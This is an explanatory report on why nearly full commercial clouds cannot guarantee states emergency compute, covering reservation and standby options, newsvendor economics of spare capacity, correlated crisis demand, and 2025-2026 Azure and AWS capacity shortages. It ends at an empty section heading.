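# Reserved Compute Capacity for Emergencies: Why Nearly Full Clouds Cannot Guarantee Access and What States Can Do

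## What reserved compute capacity is and the four ways a state can get it

Reserved compute capacity is computing power that a customer secures before needing it, either by holding machines or by buying a right to claim them. Governments have an interest in it because they increasingly do their military, intelligence and emergency work on computers rented from a few commercial companies. Deseret News (2025) reported that the US federal government is concentrating more of its most sensitive data and critical work with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google. Renting usually suits an agency, but in an emergency it may need several thousand machines within hours, and the company may have none free.

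According to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that AWS had largely sold its large blocks of committed capacity through 2027 and had allocated part of 2028. AWS still keeps some headroom for customers who ask without notice, but engineers who discussed Jassy's remarks described trouble getting even ordinary machines that way, at AWS and elsewhere.

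### What a cloud provider sells

Compute means processing capacity, but in discussions of AI the word often refers to the specialised chips that train and run models (Nagar and Eaves, 2025, *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*). These chips are called accelerators, and most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations in parallel. A cloud provider fills data centres with accelerators and other computers and rents them out over the internet, so a customer can use a large machine for an afternoon without building one.

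The natural unit of compute is the accelerator-hour, one accelerator running for one hour. Traders have begun to treat it as a commodity. In May 2026 the exchange operator CME Group and the data firm Silicon Data announced futures on the rental price of accelerators. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) gives the size of one contract as 730 hours, roughly a month's full use of a single chip. A state that wants 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators for thirty days needs 3.6 million accelerator-hours. Nagar and Eaves estimate that the National AI Research Resource pilot, through which the US government and its corporate partners give researchers access to computing, amounts to roughly 5,000 H100s. People measure whole data centres by electrical power instead. Amazon's 2025 plan for new government capacity, for example, came to 1.3 gigawatts.

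Location matters as much as quantity. *Global infrastructure* defines an AWS region as a physical location with several availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections. According to AWS's *Availability Zones*, the zones in a region are up to about 100 kilometres apart, far enough that one fire or flood should not reach two of them. A customer usually asks for machines in a particular zone, and free machines on another continent may not help if the data is too large to move quickly. Classified work also needs a facility officially accredited to process such data, and most commercial data centres are not.

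Utilisation can mean the share of installed capacity that has been sold or the share that is running, and the two can be very different. Suppose a provider has 10,000 accelerators and has sold 9,500, of which 6,000 are running. Its utilisation is 95% by the first measure and 60% by the second. The provider can offer a government only the 500 unsold accelerators, because customers have paid for the other 3,500 idle ones and control them for now. A government that relied on the 60% figure could therefore overestimate how much capacity is available.

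### Why a state cannot store compute

A state can buy oil in a quiet year and store it for a war, but it cannot store compute, because an accelerator-hour that nobody uses is lost. OpenAI's comparison of a compute reserve to a petroleum reserve therefore fails on this point. *Two-Sided Market Design for Goods with Perishable Utility* (Zang and Andrade, 2025) says that unused capacity "vanishes the instant the window closes" and names electricity as the closest analogue. *AI Token Futures Market* (Xing, 2026) likewise classes cloud compute with electricity and bandwidth as a good that no one can store.

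A state that keeps 1,000 accelerators idle for a year pays for 8.76 million accelerator-hours. Because unused hours cannot be stored, in an emergency it can draw only 1,000 accelerator-hours every hour, the same as if it had taken possession of the machines the day before. The state is paying for certainty that the machines will be available, and it must keep paying for as long as it wants that certainty. Electricity grids face the same problem, and their operators pay some power stations to stand ready.

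A state can partly get around this by storing the results of computation, such as trained models or maps prepared in advance, and by postponing less urgent work in a crisis. It could also stockpile chips, but they would need power, cooling and a network before they could be used. Xing puts the time to build a new data centre at 18 to 36 months and Nvidia's product cycle at 18 to 24, so the chips would also age while they waited. Futures would not secure capacity either, because CME's contracts settle in cash. A state holding them would receive money if rental prices rose, but would still have to find the accelerators. The contracts still awaited regulatory approval when *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* appeared in October 2026.

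### On demand, by reservation, on standby, or by ownership

The simplest option is for a state to rent capacity on demand when an emergency arises. The state pays nothing for idle machines, because the provider pays for any spares it keeps and recovers the cost through the prices it charges all customers, but the state bears the whole risk of a shortage. In *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* (2025), Sochat and Milroy of the US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory argue that the on-demand model does not work without sufficient supply. Customers often have to apply for a quota, a limit on how many machines they may request, and the machines may be unavailable even after the provider grants it. In one performance study, the cloud could only partly fill a request, and the researchers ran up a $4,000 charge while waiting for the remaining machines, which never came.

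Providers also sell some of their spare machines as pre-emptible capacity, at discounts of close to 90%, on condition that they can take the machines back at any time. Those terms make it unsuitable for a system such as air defence, but they also mean that some of a provider's machines are used by customers who have already agreed to give them up.

Under a capacity reservation, the provider sets aside a number of machines for one customer. The customer pays even when the machines are idle. Sochat and Milroy note that AWS, for example, bills them at the on-demand price. The provider bears the risk of shortage only for the reserved number of machines and the agreed period. If an emergency needs twice as many, the state has no guarantee of getting the other half. Google Cloud's *Reserve capacity through your account team* offers "very high assurance" to customers who book accelerators for a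 set period from a set date, and Google has to approve each request.

That approval matters because a reservation itself ties up scarce machines. AWS's *How do I troubleshoot InsufficientInstanceCapacity errors* recommends reserving in advance for critical work but warns that customers cannot create a reservation if there isn't enough capacity. So a state has to reserve while machines are still free, which usually means before it knows it will need them. A "reserved instance" is, according to Sochat and Milroy, similar to a volume discount for committing to one or three years; holding machines for a customer is a separate product.

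Under a standby agreement, the state pays a provider a retainer for the right to use machines in an emergency. Other customers use the machines until activation, when the state exercises that right and the provider moves those customers off. Very little capacity stands idle, so the state pays far less while it waits than it would for a reservation of the same size. But the state risks the machines not being cleared in time, and the displaced customers face the shortage instead.

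Something similar happened without any agreement in 2020, when the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, a group of governments, companies and universities, turned supercomputers over to pandemic research. This delayed other scientific projects, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a White House blueprint for a permanent version of the effort.

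A state that owns its compute pays for the buildings, chips, power and staff, even when the machines are idle. No supplier can turn it away, but it can still run short if it builds too little. Dodge (2024), writing on proposals for a US public cloud, observes that the federal government would first need to obtain GPUs, and it would be bidding for them against the cloud companies it hoped to depend on less. Existing public compute mostly serves researchers, and Nagar and Eaves judge nearly all the American programmes too small even for that. A state can reduce the cost of idle machines by running ordinary research on them and stopping it in a crisis, though this would interrupt its scientists' work just as a standby agreement interrupts that of commercial customers.

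Reservations, standby rights and owned machines all count as a compute reserve when a state arranges them for emergencies, but buying on demand does not. Governments may also have legal powers to make a supplier serve them first, though using these powers only changes whose work stops and does not add machines.

### A data centre that breaks and a cloud that is full

An outage and a shortage look the same to a user because the machine does not start in either case. They have different causes, and the usual protection against outages does little against shortages.

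An outage happens when something fails. *Critical Infrastructure and the Cloud*, from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, describes several. In 2012 a storm near Washington cut the power to an AWS data centre and took Instagram and other sites down for hours. In December 2020 a storage error in the service that checks users' identities made Gmail, YouTube and other Google services unreachable for about 45 minutes. Demand caused neither outage, and customers got their machines back once engineers had repaired the fault.

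In a capacity shortage, the cloud provider's systems work normally, but other customers are using the machines. AWS returns the message "We currently do not have sufficient capacity in the Availability Zone you requested." It advises customers to wait a few minutes, request fewer machines, or try another zone or type of machine. Those options can be acceptable for a customer running a website, but an agency that needs a specific accelerator in an accredited facility may be unable to use any of them.

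The standard defence against an outage is to spread a service over several zones and run more machines than it needs. AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* recommends 50% extra for three zones. A service that needs 300 machines runs 150 in each zone, so if one zone fails, the other two still have 300 between them. AWS prefers this to launching replacements after the failure because the software that launches new machines is complicated and more likely to malfunction during an incident. AWS is planning for breakdowns here and assumes that there will be machines to launch.

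An agency that follows the rule can still run out of machines in a shortage, because its extra machines cover only the loss of a zone under normal load. If an emergency triples the load, the agency needs more machines than it has, and spreading requests over three zones doesn't help when all three are full. A zone outage and a shortage can also happen together, because when one zone goes down, every customer without spare machines requests replacements in the others at once. A war, such as the one in Iran in 2026, can wreck data centres and raise military demand for the machines that are left. When the White House asked for views on a computing reserve, Hewlett Packard Enterprise warned that the crisis itself might disrupt the resources that make up the reserve.

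### Which emergencies need an answer in hours

How much reserved capacity matters depends on how long the work can wait. Intelligence analysis and targeting, which means choosing and checking what armed forces will strike, often cannot wait at all. A missile launcher that a satellite photographs in the morning may be somewhere else by noon, so images sorted a day later may no longer show where it is. Much of this work also uses classified data, which limits the choice of data centres even when others have spare capacity.

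Cyber defence is similarly urgent, because an intruder can keep moving through the network while analysts search records for traces of the intrusion. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) notes that federal agencies and infrastructure operators are beginning to rely on AI for cybersecurity and emergency management, which makes data centres more valuable targets for physical attack. The same event could therefore increase the need for compute and reduce the supply.

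Epidemic modelling is urgent too, but on a scale of days and weeks. The COVID-19 consortium had a working procedure within its first week. It reviewed more than 180 proposals from scientists and matched the successful ones to machines. The research covered the structure of the virus, its spread, possible drugs and the delivery of medical supplies, and could tolerate a week's delay. The National Science and Technology Council considered the consortium's model inadequate for cybersecurity and defence because it supported only fundamental research that scientists could publish. The model would also have been too slow, since there is no time to review proposals during an intrusion.

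So a state's emergency computing needs differ in urgency. Some work could wait for a reservation that starts next week or for a supercomputer centre to clear its queue, but for the rest, capacity that arrives on the third day would be useless. The consortium's executive committee and Hewlett Packard Enterprise both suggested sorting a reserve's resources into classes along these lines, with a separate class for real-time work.

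People still disagree about whether a state should pay in quiet years for machines, or rights to machines, that it may never use, and about how many it should pay for and for what work. Paying nothing saves money in every year without an emergency, but when one comes the government must compete with other customers for capacity or use its legal powers to get it. If it does pay, it must choose a quantity without knowing what the emergency will be, and justify the expense each year to people who can see the machines sitting idle.

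## How a cloud provider decides how much spare capacity to keep

A state considering paying for reserved compute first needs to know how much spare capacity a cloud provider would keep anyway. The provider has to decide this long before it knows what customers will want. Liu, Mellou and colleagues point out in *Efficient Cloud Server Deployment Under Demand Uncertainty* that a provider must plan and prepare the infrastructure before it can install servers. It therefore can't respond to a surge by adding machines that week. Economists treat the decision as a bet on uncertain demand.

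### The newsvendor rule

Suppose an accelerator costs the provider c dollars an hour whether or not anyone uses it, and earns p dollars in each hour that a customer rents it. The provider has Q accelerators and is considering one more. The extra machine costs c for certain, but it earns p only if demand turns out to be greater than Q, because otherwise one of the existing machines would be free to do the work. Its expected earnings are therefore p multiplied by the chance that demand exceeds Q. That chance shrinks with every machine the provider adds, so it keeps adding until expected earnings have fallen to c, which happens when

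chance that demand exceeds capacity = c / p

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor rule, after a seller who has to buy the morning's papers before knowing how many people will want one and can't sell the leftovers the next day.

An idle machine costs nearly as much as a busy one. Kingsley (2026), in *Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads*, models an installation of 720 accelerators and estimates that capital makes up 87.3% of the full cost and electricity 3.7%. Kingsley assumed many of the inputs, including the hardware price, so the exact shares are uncertain, but electricity would have to cost many times more for idling a machine to save much.

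Suppose c = $2, p = $4, and demand follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a mean of 100,000 accelerators and a standard deviation of 10,000. These figures and those derived from them below are illustrative, though not far from real ones. Sochat and Milroy report that AWS charged $31.46 an hour for a machine with eight H100s booked in advance, or just under $4 per accelerator. Since c/p is 50%, the provider stops adding capacity at the level that demand exceeds half the time, which is 100,000 accelerators. It keeps no margin above average demand and is full half the time. Any other amount of capacity would earn it less.

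The practical meaning of "half the time" depends on why demand is uncertain. If demand varies by the hour, shortages are frequent but short, and customers can try again later. If the uncertainty is about growth over the next year, as it is when a provider orders buildings, there is an even chance that the region fills up and stays full for months.

Suppose a state loses $50 for every accelerator-hour it needs and can't get. With $50 in place of p, the acceptable chance of a shortage is 4%, and keeping it that low takes about 117,500 accelerators. The extra 17,500 cost about $307 million a year. The table shows the results for other losses.

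| Loss from a missing accelerator-hour | Acceptable chance of shortage | Accelerators held | Average unmet demand (accelerators) | Yearly cost of machines above 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 (the provider's lost sale) | 50% | 100,000 | 3,990 | none |
| $20 | 10% | 112,800 | 470 | $225 million |
| $50 | 4% | 117,500 | 160 | $307 million |
| $200 | 1% | 123,300 | 30 | $408 million |

The $307 million is a gross figure. The provider would rent the extra machines to some of the customers it now turns away, bringing in about $134 million a year. Holding the machines would therefore leave the provider about $173 million worse off, which is roughly what a state would have to pay.

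The calculation also overstates the value of spare capacity, because it counts every missing hour as a $50 loss, while most of the customers turned away in a shortage would be ordinary businesses that lose much less. A state that needs only 2,000 accelerators would do better to buy first claim on that many than to pay for a region so large that customers are almost never turned away.

Hummel and Schwarz (2022), two economists at Microsoft, get a much lower chance of a shortage from the same rule. *Efficient Capacity Provisioning for Firms with Multiple Locations* replaces the price p with V, the value of the machine to the customer. They argue that in a competitive and fast-growing market a provider's long-run profit depends on the value it creates, so it will build as if it bore its customers' losses. They say this value is often orders of magnitude above the cost of capacity, which makes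 the chance of a shortage typically less than 1%. The last row of the table shows this case for the example.

So the same model can justify a spare margin of zero or 23%, depending on whether providers measure a shortage by the price they fail to collect or by the customer's loss. Hummel and Schwarz wrote in January 2022 that major clouds very rarely ran short. Jassy's remark that AWS had largely sold its big blocks of capacity through 2027 fits a margin of zero better, but a provider that built generously and underestimated the AI boom would also be full.

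### Pooling and correlated demand

A provider needs less spare capacity than its customers would need separately, because fluctuations in their demand partly cancel out. Take 1,000 customers who each use 100 accelerators on average, with a standard deviation of 50. If their needs are independent, the standard deviation of the total is 50 × √1,000, or about 1,580 accelerators, which is 1.6% of the mean, compared with 50% for each customer. The provider can then keep the chance of a shortage at 4% with only about 2,800 spare accelerators.

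A small amount of correlation undoes most of this. If each customer's standard deviation is a share s of its mean, and any two of the n customers have a correlation of ρ, the formula that Kingsley uses gives the variation of the total as

s × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

With s = 50%, n = 1,000 and ρ = 0.05, total demand varies by 11.3% of its mean, and the buffer for a 4% chance of shortage grows from 2,800 machines to about 19,800. This happens even though a correlation of 0.05 is so weak that knowing one customer's demand barely helps predict another's. Signing up more customers hardly reduces this percentage, because the small part of demand that everyone shares doesn't cancel out. As n grows, the expression approaches s√ρ, which here is 11.2%.

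In calm times, cloud demand has looked much more like the independent case. Kilcioglu, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Usage Patterns and the Economics of the Public Cloud*, studied four months of logs from a major provider. The number of machines rented in a region typically varied by 2–3% over a day or a week, and by less than 6% even in the most variable region. They also compared each customer's demand with total demand in the region and found very few customers who made the regional swings worse.

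However, capacity did not run out during those four months, so the data can't show how customers behave in an emergency. The study also measured how many machines customers rented, not how heavily they used them, and many customers left their machines on. Actual processor use in a typical data centre swung by about 30% between peak and trough over a week. Kilcioglu and colleagues expected that if customers rented only what they used, the swings in demand could reach about half of a data centre's capacity.

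Demand for AI services may already be more correlated across users. *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (Zhu, 2026) cites a public marketplace for AI models that handles 2.6 times as much text in its busiest hour of the day as in its quietest. A fleet just large enough for that peak would be only 69% busy on average. Demand is correlated because people are awake at the same hours, and a provider can plan for that.

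An emergency produces correlation that a provider can't plan for in the same way, because a single event increases demand from customers who are normally unrelated. On the day a war starts, a defence ministry wants to process satellite images, banks and power companies want to search their networks for intruders, and news sites want to serve far more readers. Customers who expect a shortage may also request machines before they need them, which brings the shortage forward. Suppose the correlation among the 1,000 customers rises from 0.05 to 0.3. Even if average demand stays the same, the variation in total demand rises from 11.3% to 27.4% of the mean, and the buffer of 19,800 machines is too small about 24% of the time instead of 4%.

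Correlated demand also weakens the protection of having several regions. If three regions each have a 4% chance of being full, all three are full at once for about half an hour a year when their demand is independent, and about 350 hours a year when it is perfectly correlated. Hummel and Schwarz make the general point that customers who can run their work in any region are very cheap to serve if the regions' shortages are independent, but not if they coincide. Classified work has to stay in accredited facilities, so it gets little benefit from multiple regions in either case.

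Hummel and Schwarz show that a small region needs proportionally more spare capacity to keep the chance of a shortage the same. If customers' demand is independent, a region with a hundredth as many customers needs a buffer ten times as large relative to its demand. In March 2020, Microsoft's average prices for six types of machine were 10–20% higher in the smallest third of its regions than in the largest third. This fits the theory, though small regions may also cost more for other reasons. A region open only to government customers needs a proportionally larger buffer both because it has fewer customers and because they all face the same emergencies.

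### How pre-emptible sales fill the buffer

Dierks and Seuken (2022) note in *Cloud Pricing* that providers must always hold many idle machines, for example for maintenance or for customers with long-term contracts. Providers can rent out these machines as pre-emptible capacity until they need them.

Pre-emptible sales change the newsvendor calculation. If a machine that no full-price customer wants still earns s dollars as pre-emptible capacity, the provider risks losing only c − s on it, and the acceptable chance of a shortage becomes (c − s)/(p − s). With s = $1 in the example, that chance drops from 50% to 33%, and the provider holds about 104,300 accelerators instead of 100,000.

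Zhu proves a version of this for companies that run AI models for others. These companies have urgent customers, who want answers immediately, and patient ones, who pay less and can wait for hours. In Zhu's example, where accelerators cost $2.50 an hour, a provider without patient customers would fail its urgent ones 5.8% to 7.7% of the time, depending on the model. If the provider can sell leftover capacity to patient customers for half the price at which an extra machine would pay for itself, the failure rate falls to between 3.0% and 4.0%.

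Zhu also simulated a week on 512 accelerators, during which a product launch doubled urgent demand for the largest model and, two days later, the grid operator cut the power supply. The provider kept its promised speed for urgent users through both events. This was a simulation with surges that Zhu chose, but the mechanism is plausible and works in a state's favour, because customers who can wait pay for machines that the provider can quickly free for urgent work.

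A state can still overestimate what the buffer would give it. An accelerator doing patient work handles many requests together, which raises its total output but slows each answer. Urgent work needs faster answers, so it has to run in smaller groups. With Zhu's settings, each unit of urgent output displaces between 1.24 and 1.51 units of patient output, so a planner who counted the buffer's normal output as emergency capacity would overestimate that capacity by 24–51%.

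The buffer also goes to whoever asks first at full price. If thousands of commercial customers rush to the cloud in the first hours of a crisis, they can use up the pre-emptible machines before a ministry has finished its request. Providers also have a reason to limit how many pre-emptible machines they offer. Dierks and Seuken warn that these cheap machines may draw customers away from full-price ones.

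### Why a provider does not insure against a public emergency

A provider earns the same $4 from an accelerator whether it tracks missiles or runs a shopping assistant. If the provider has no machine for missile tracking, it loses a $4 sale, and other people bear the rest of the damage. This difference between private and public loss may be modest in an ordinary shortage, but it is very large in a rare emergency, and the normal curve used so far does not show it.

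If demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100,000 and a standard deviation of 10,000, it exceeds 150,000 in about one hour in 3.5 million, or one hour every 400 years. But demand during wars and epidemics doesn't follow the same distribution as demand on ordinary days. Suppose instead that emergencies take up 2% of all hours (about five months in twenty years) and that demand during them averages 150,000.

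The newsvendor rule still applies, but even a provider that knows the exact chance of an emergency adds only about 260 accelerators to its 100,000. The other machines needed in an emergency would each cost $2 every hour but earn $4 in only one hour out of fifty, an average of 8 cents an hour. No sensible company with shareholders would buy them, even a patriotic one.

Whether a state should buy these machines depends on what it loses without them. A machine that is useful in only one hour out of fifty costs $100 per useful hour. That is worth paying if the state loses $1,000 for each missing hour, but not if it loses $50, even though the same $50 justified 17,500 extra machines for everyday fluctuations. Losses in air defence may well be in the higher range, while those from a map that arrives a day late probably aren't. If the machines earn $1 an hour from pre-emptible sales the rest of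 the time, the cost per useful hour falls to about $51, provided that enough customers want tens of thousands of cheap accelerators they might lose at any moment.

Both important numbers here are guesses. Nobody knows how often such emergencies will happen. If they take up 1% of hours instead of 2%, the $100 becomes $200. The loss from a missing hour is even harder to estimate, because it depends on what the state would have used the machine for.

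### Prices, contracts and reputation

A provider that could charge $100 an hour during an emergency would have a reason to keep spare machines for one. In the model, such scarcity prices eliminate the gap between private and public value, as long as customers can pay what the compute is worth to them. But cloud companies have mostly not priced this way. Hummel and Schwarz observed that list prices did not follow short-run changes in demand, and as of January 2022 they knew of no major provider that had ever raised the price of a virtual machine, the standard unit that clouds rent out.

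Surge pricing can also reward a provider for building too little. Suppose customers bid for machines and the price jumps to V whenever demand exceeds supply. A provider that builds less, so that the chance of a shortage doubles, raises its average price by 50% to 100% and profits from the shortage it caused. Strong competition would weaken this incentive, but a few companies dominate the cloud. A provider might also doubt that a government at war would let it charge $100 for something that cost $4 the week before, and if it expects a price cap, it won't build extra capacity for the surge.

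Long contracts make demand more predictable, so a provider needs less spare capacity. In a boom, they also make spare capacity more expensive to keep. If customers are queuing to book machines in advance, holding one back for on-demand users costs the provider the revenue from a booking, which is more than the $2 it costs to own the machine. Airlines face the same choice when they decide how many seats to keep for late passengers who pay full fare.

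In the prices that Sochat and Milroy collected, an AWS machine that cost $31.46 an hour when booked in advance cost between $55.04 and $92.46 on demand. If advance customers would take every machine on offer, it pays AWS to hold one back only when the chance of renting it on demand is at least 34–57%, depending on the on-demand price. On-demand capacity would then run out at least a third of the time. Some capacity would still sit idle, but customers would already have booked it.

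The best argument that providers will keep spare capacity without state payment is that shortages hurt their reputation. A customer who can't get machines may take its business elsewhere, so the provider can lose more than one sale. Zhu assumes that failing an urgent customer costs the provider five times the price in refunds and goodwill, on top of the lost sale. In the example above, the provider would then lose $24 per missing hour instead of $4 and would hold about 113,800 accelerators. If it also earned $1 an hour from pre-emptible sales, it would hold about 117,100, almost exactly what the state with a $50 loss wanted.

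A provider that worries about its reputation may therefore keep enough spare capacity for everyday fluctuations without public money. But the multiple of five is an assumption, and it probably doesn't hold in an emergency. Customers can punish a provider for running out only if another provider has room, and a war or an epidemic can fill all of them at once. Customers may also be more forgiving when the reason for a shortage is obvious. Even 117,100 machines would be 32,900 short of the 150,000 that the emergency would require.

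A customer can also pay for the ability to get capacity quickly, without paying for the capacity itself. Zhou, Zhang and Peng (2026), in *Dynamic Cloud Service-Capacity Deployment with Costly Response Readiness*, study a company that has launched an AI product and doesn't know how popular it will be. At each review, the company decides how much capacity to add and, separately, whether to keep paying for arrangements that let it quickly get more, such as priority access, a supplier on standby or a budget approved in advance. Sometimes it should add no capacity but keep paying for these arrangements. If it stops, it can't get them back before the launch period is over, so it may be unable to add capacity quickly if demand rises.

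A state in a quiet year is in a similar position, but Zhou and colleagues assume in their basic model that a company that has kept up its arrangements gets its capacity promptly, up to a set limit. To keep such a promise, a provider needs machines that it can free in time. A provider that sold the same promise to 1,000 customers could back it with a small pool of machines while their needs were independent, but in a war many of them would ask for their capacity in the same week.

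## How full the commercial clouds were in 2025 and 2026

No cloud provider publishes its utilisation, so outsiders have to infer it from what executives told investors, the notices companies posted when machines ran out, and customers' complaints. This evidence suggests that in 2025 and 2026 Microsoft and Amazon sold nearly all the capacity they could install, and that some regions had nothing left for new customers while others still had room.

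### What the providers told investors

Microsoft has given the most detail. On its July 2026 earnings call, finance chief Amy Hood said that demand for Azure, the company's cloud, still exceeded supply, and called it "a relatively extreme moment". The sales results reported on the call are stronger evidence of a shortage than her description. During the spring quarter, Microsoft brought some capacity online ahead of schedule and got more work out of its existing processors. Customers bought the extra capacity before the quarter ended, and Azure's revenue grew 43%, faster than the company had expected. If Azure had already had plenty of free machines, the extra capacity would have made little difference to its sales.

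Microsoft repeatedly underestimated how long the shortage would last. In January 2025 Hood expected supply and demand to be in better shape by June, and in July she hoped for December. In October, Insurance Journal (2025) reported, citing people familiar with internal forecasts, that Microsoft would restrict new Azure subscriptions in Northern Virginia and Texas until the middle of 2026. Later that month Microsoft told investors that the shortage would last until at least June 2026 (Foley, 2025). On the July 2026 call, Hood gave no estimate (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). A state that put off a decision on reserves in January 2025 because the shortage looked temporary would still have been waiting in July 2026.

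Azure's revenue rose 48% to $33.17 billion in the quarter to September 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*). Microsoft had forecast growth of about 45% and exceeded it even though some of the capacity it rents from other companies arrived late (NDTV Profit, *Microsoft's Surging Cloud Sales Show AI Spending Paying Off*). So a cloud that its owner calls full can still sell more, perhaps because engineers keep finding ways to get more out of the installed machines. But Microsoft finds this extra capacity over months and sells it immediately, so an agency couldn't count on it in an emergency.

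In July 2026 Amazon's Jassy likewise told investors that even $220 billion of capital spending would not provide enough capacity for all of the year's demand (Boston 25 News, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*). By October Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, and Jassy said that customers were "gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

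At that rate Amazon installs about 6,200 accelerators a day, so it would need less than 20 hours to install the 5,000 that a state might want for a month-long emergency. The comparison is rough, because Amazon's own chips differ from H100s and the machines go to data centres around the world, most of them not accredited for classified work. Still, 5,000 accelerators is a small number for a company of this size. Other customers have already bought most of what arrives, so diverting a day's installations would delay them by about a day. That would be much less disruptive than moving people off machines they are using, but Amazon would have to agree to it in advance or a government would have to order it.

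Less evidence is available for Google. Insurance Journal noted in October 2025 that Amazon and Google had both described constraints like Microsoft's. A year later, Google Cloud's quarterly revenue had doubled to $30.7 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026). That growth shows how fast Google was filling new machines, but not how many customers it turned away.

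The table compares the three companies from July to September 2026. The figure for Amazon's capital spending comes from 鲍 (2026), *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese report on Amazon's October call, and the figure for Alphabet's comes from D'Innocenzio.

| Company and cloud | Cloud revenue | Growth in a year | Capital spending of the whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS) | $46.0 billion | 39% | $75.9 billion |
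| Microsoft (Azure) | $33.2 billion | 48% | $45.2 billion |
| Alphabet (Google Cloud) | $30.7 billion | about 100% | more than $51 billion |

Capital spending is a poor measure of new computing capacity. Amazon's total includes robots and satellites, and when the company raised its 2026 plan from $200 billion to $220 billion, Jassy gave the higher cost of memory chips as the main reason. Much of the extra $20 billion will therefore cover higher prices rather than more machines.

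### Azure East US and UK South

A customer whose data and software are in one cloud region needs machines to be available there, and Azure's East US region, in Virginia, ran short twice in ten months. The first shortage began on 29 July 2025, when demand jumped and customers got errors when they tried to create or change virtual machines. Microsoft declared the problem solved on 5 August, but *Sudden spike in demand causes issues in Azure East US region*, from the technology news digest Briefly, reports that administrators kept running into it afterwards. *Azure Capacity Issues*, from TrustedTech, a firm that sells advice on the problem, reports that general-purpose machines were in short supply as well as accelerators.

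Microsoft advised customers to try other types of machine or move to East US 2, a separate region. Three weeks after the supposed fix, the database company MongoDB was getting capacity errors in East US 2 as well, and in West US 2 and Germany West Central. According to MongoDB's *Capacity Constrained Azure regions eastus, eastus2, germanywestcentral and more* (2025), its engineers worked around the errors for most customers within two days by changing their own software, and advised customers on the smallest machines to move to larger ones. MongoDB did not say what had filled these regions, but a second region is a less reliable backup if every customer of the first is advised to move there.

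The second shortage, in May 2026, is better documented because Workspot's *Azure East US Capacity Constraints Impacting Virtual Desktop Availability* (2026) preserves Microsoft's notice. Workspot, which sells virtual desktops (office computers that run in the cloud), warned customers on 21 May that machines in East US might fail to start, resume or restart. Microsoft attributed this to increased demand and said it was working to "restore healthy buffers". Desktops already running were not at risk unless someone restarted them.

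This matters for a state that plans to keep its emergency machines switched off to save money. Without a reservation, switching a machine off returns it to the provider, and the customer joins the queue when it wants the machine back. Workspot suggested turning off the automatic pause and letting desktops run all the time, at a higher cost. This is sensible for each customer but makes the shortage worse, because nobody else can use the idle machines while they stay rented.

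UK South, the larger of Azure's two British regions, was short of capacity for longer. In the spring of 2026, Computer Weekly's *Azure customers up in arms over ‘full’ UK South region* collected complaints, some sent to the magazine and some posted on Reddit. One company had moved 75% of its staff to virtual desktops in the region, using about 40 virtual processors, when Microsoft refused to provide more. At that ratio, the remaining staff needed about 13 more, fewer than many single servers contain. The company tried several types of machine and escalated its requests, and said Microsoft told it that the region's owner would refuse them for lack of capacity.

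The company's clients required it to keep their data in the UK, so it could not use a cloud region in another country. The other British region, UK West, has a single data centre and no availability zones. Owen Sayers, an independent consultant, told Computer Weekly that UK West offered two types of GPU, compared with ten in UK South. Some customers blamed Microsoft for giving AI priority over ordinary services, though none of them could see how it allocated capacity.

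Microsoft replied that its roughly 80 regions worldwide give customers flexibility, and that it continuously adjusts how it allocates resources in the UK to support "existing customer workloads". It neither confirmed nor denied that UK South was full. A public body that must keep its data in Britain can use only two of those regions, and support for existing workloads would do little for one that suddenly needs ten times as many machines.

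UK South had run short before. ITPro's *Microsoft face claims of Azure capacity issues, regional limits* reported that Microsoft had refused a British IT firm's request because of high demand in the region, and that unnamed Microsoft staff said as many as two dozen Azure data centres worldwide had limited capacity. The Telegraph linked that shortage to Microsoft's support for Ukraine and the global chip shortage. If it was right about Ukraine, one government's emergency use was already competing for capacity with ordinary business use in other countries, but the claim comes from a single newspaper.

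### Why supply follows slowly

Microsoft built quickly throughout this period. It added more than two gigawatts in the year to October 2025, and then planned to increase its AI capacity by over 80% within a year and double its data-centre footprint within two, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. It added 31 data centres in one quarter and 24 in the next, which ended in September 2026, according to Martin (2026) in *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*. Even so, the shortage continued, partly because demand kept growing and partly because orders take a long time to become working machines.

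A new data centre needs land, a connection to the electricity grid, transformers to bring the voltage down, a building with cooling, and processors with their memory. Insurance Journal reported that the process can take years and that transformers and semiconductors both have long delivery times. Xing similarly estimates that a new data centre takes 18 to 36 months. Much of the capacity that customers rented in 2026 therefore came from decisions made in 2023 and 2024. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said in October 2025 that even the company's most ambitious forecasts regularly proved too low.

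Hood said on the July 2026 call that land and buildings make up a smaller share of a data centre's cost, while processors make up the largest share and have relatively short lead times. About two-thirds of Microsoft's capital spending that quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly processors. Providers therefore tend to secure sites and power early, because these take longer, and order chips late, when they know more about demand.

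The time a state needs to add emergency capacity therefore depends on what has already been built. Installing accelerators in a finished hall with spare power could take weeks or months, if the state or the provider can get the chips. Building on an empty site takes years. Neither helps in the first days of an emergency, though a state might get machines that a provider is installing that week.

Money alone doesn't prevent delays either. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the September 2026 quarter after telling investors to expect more than $50 billion, and NDTV Profit attributed the difference to late delivery of capacity from other companies. These suppliers are smaller specialists such as CoreWeave and Nebius. A government that signs a contract with a large provider may therefore depend on a second company not named in the contract.

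### How AI developers buy years ahead

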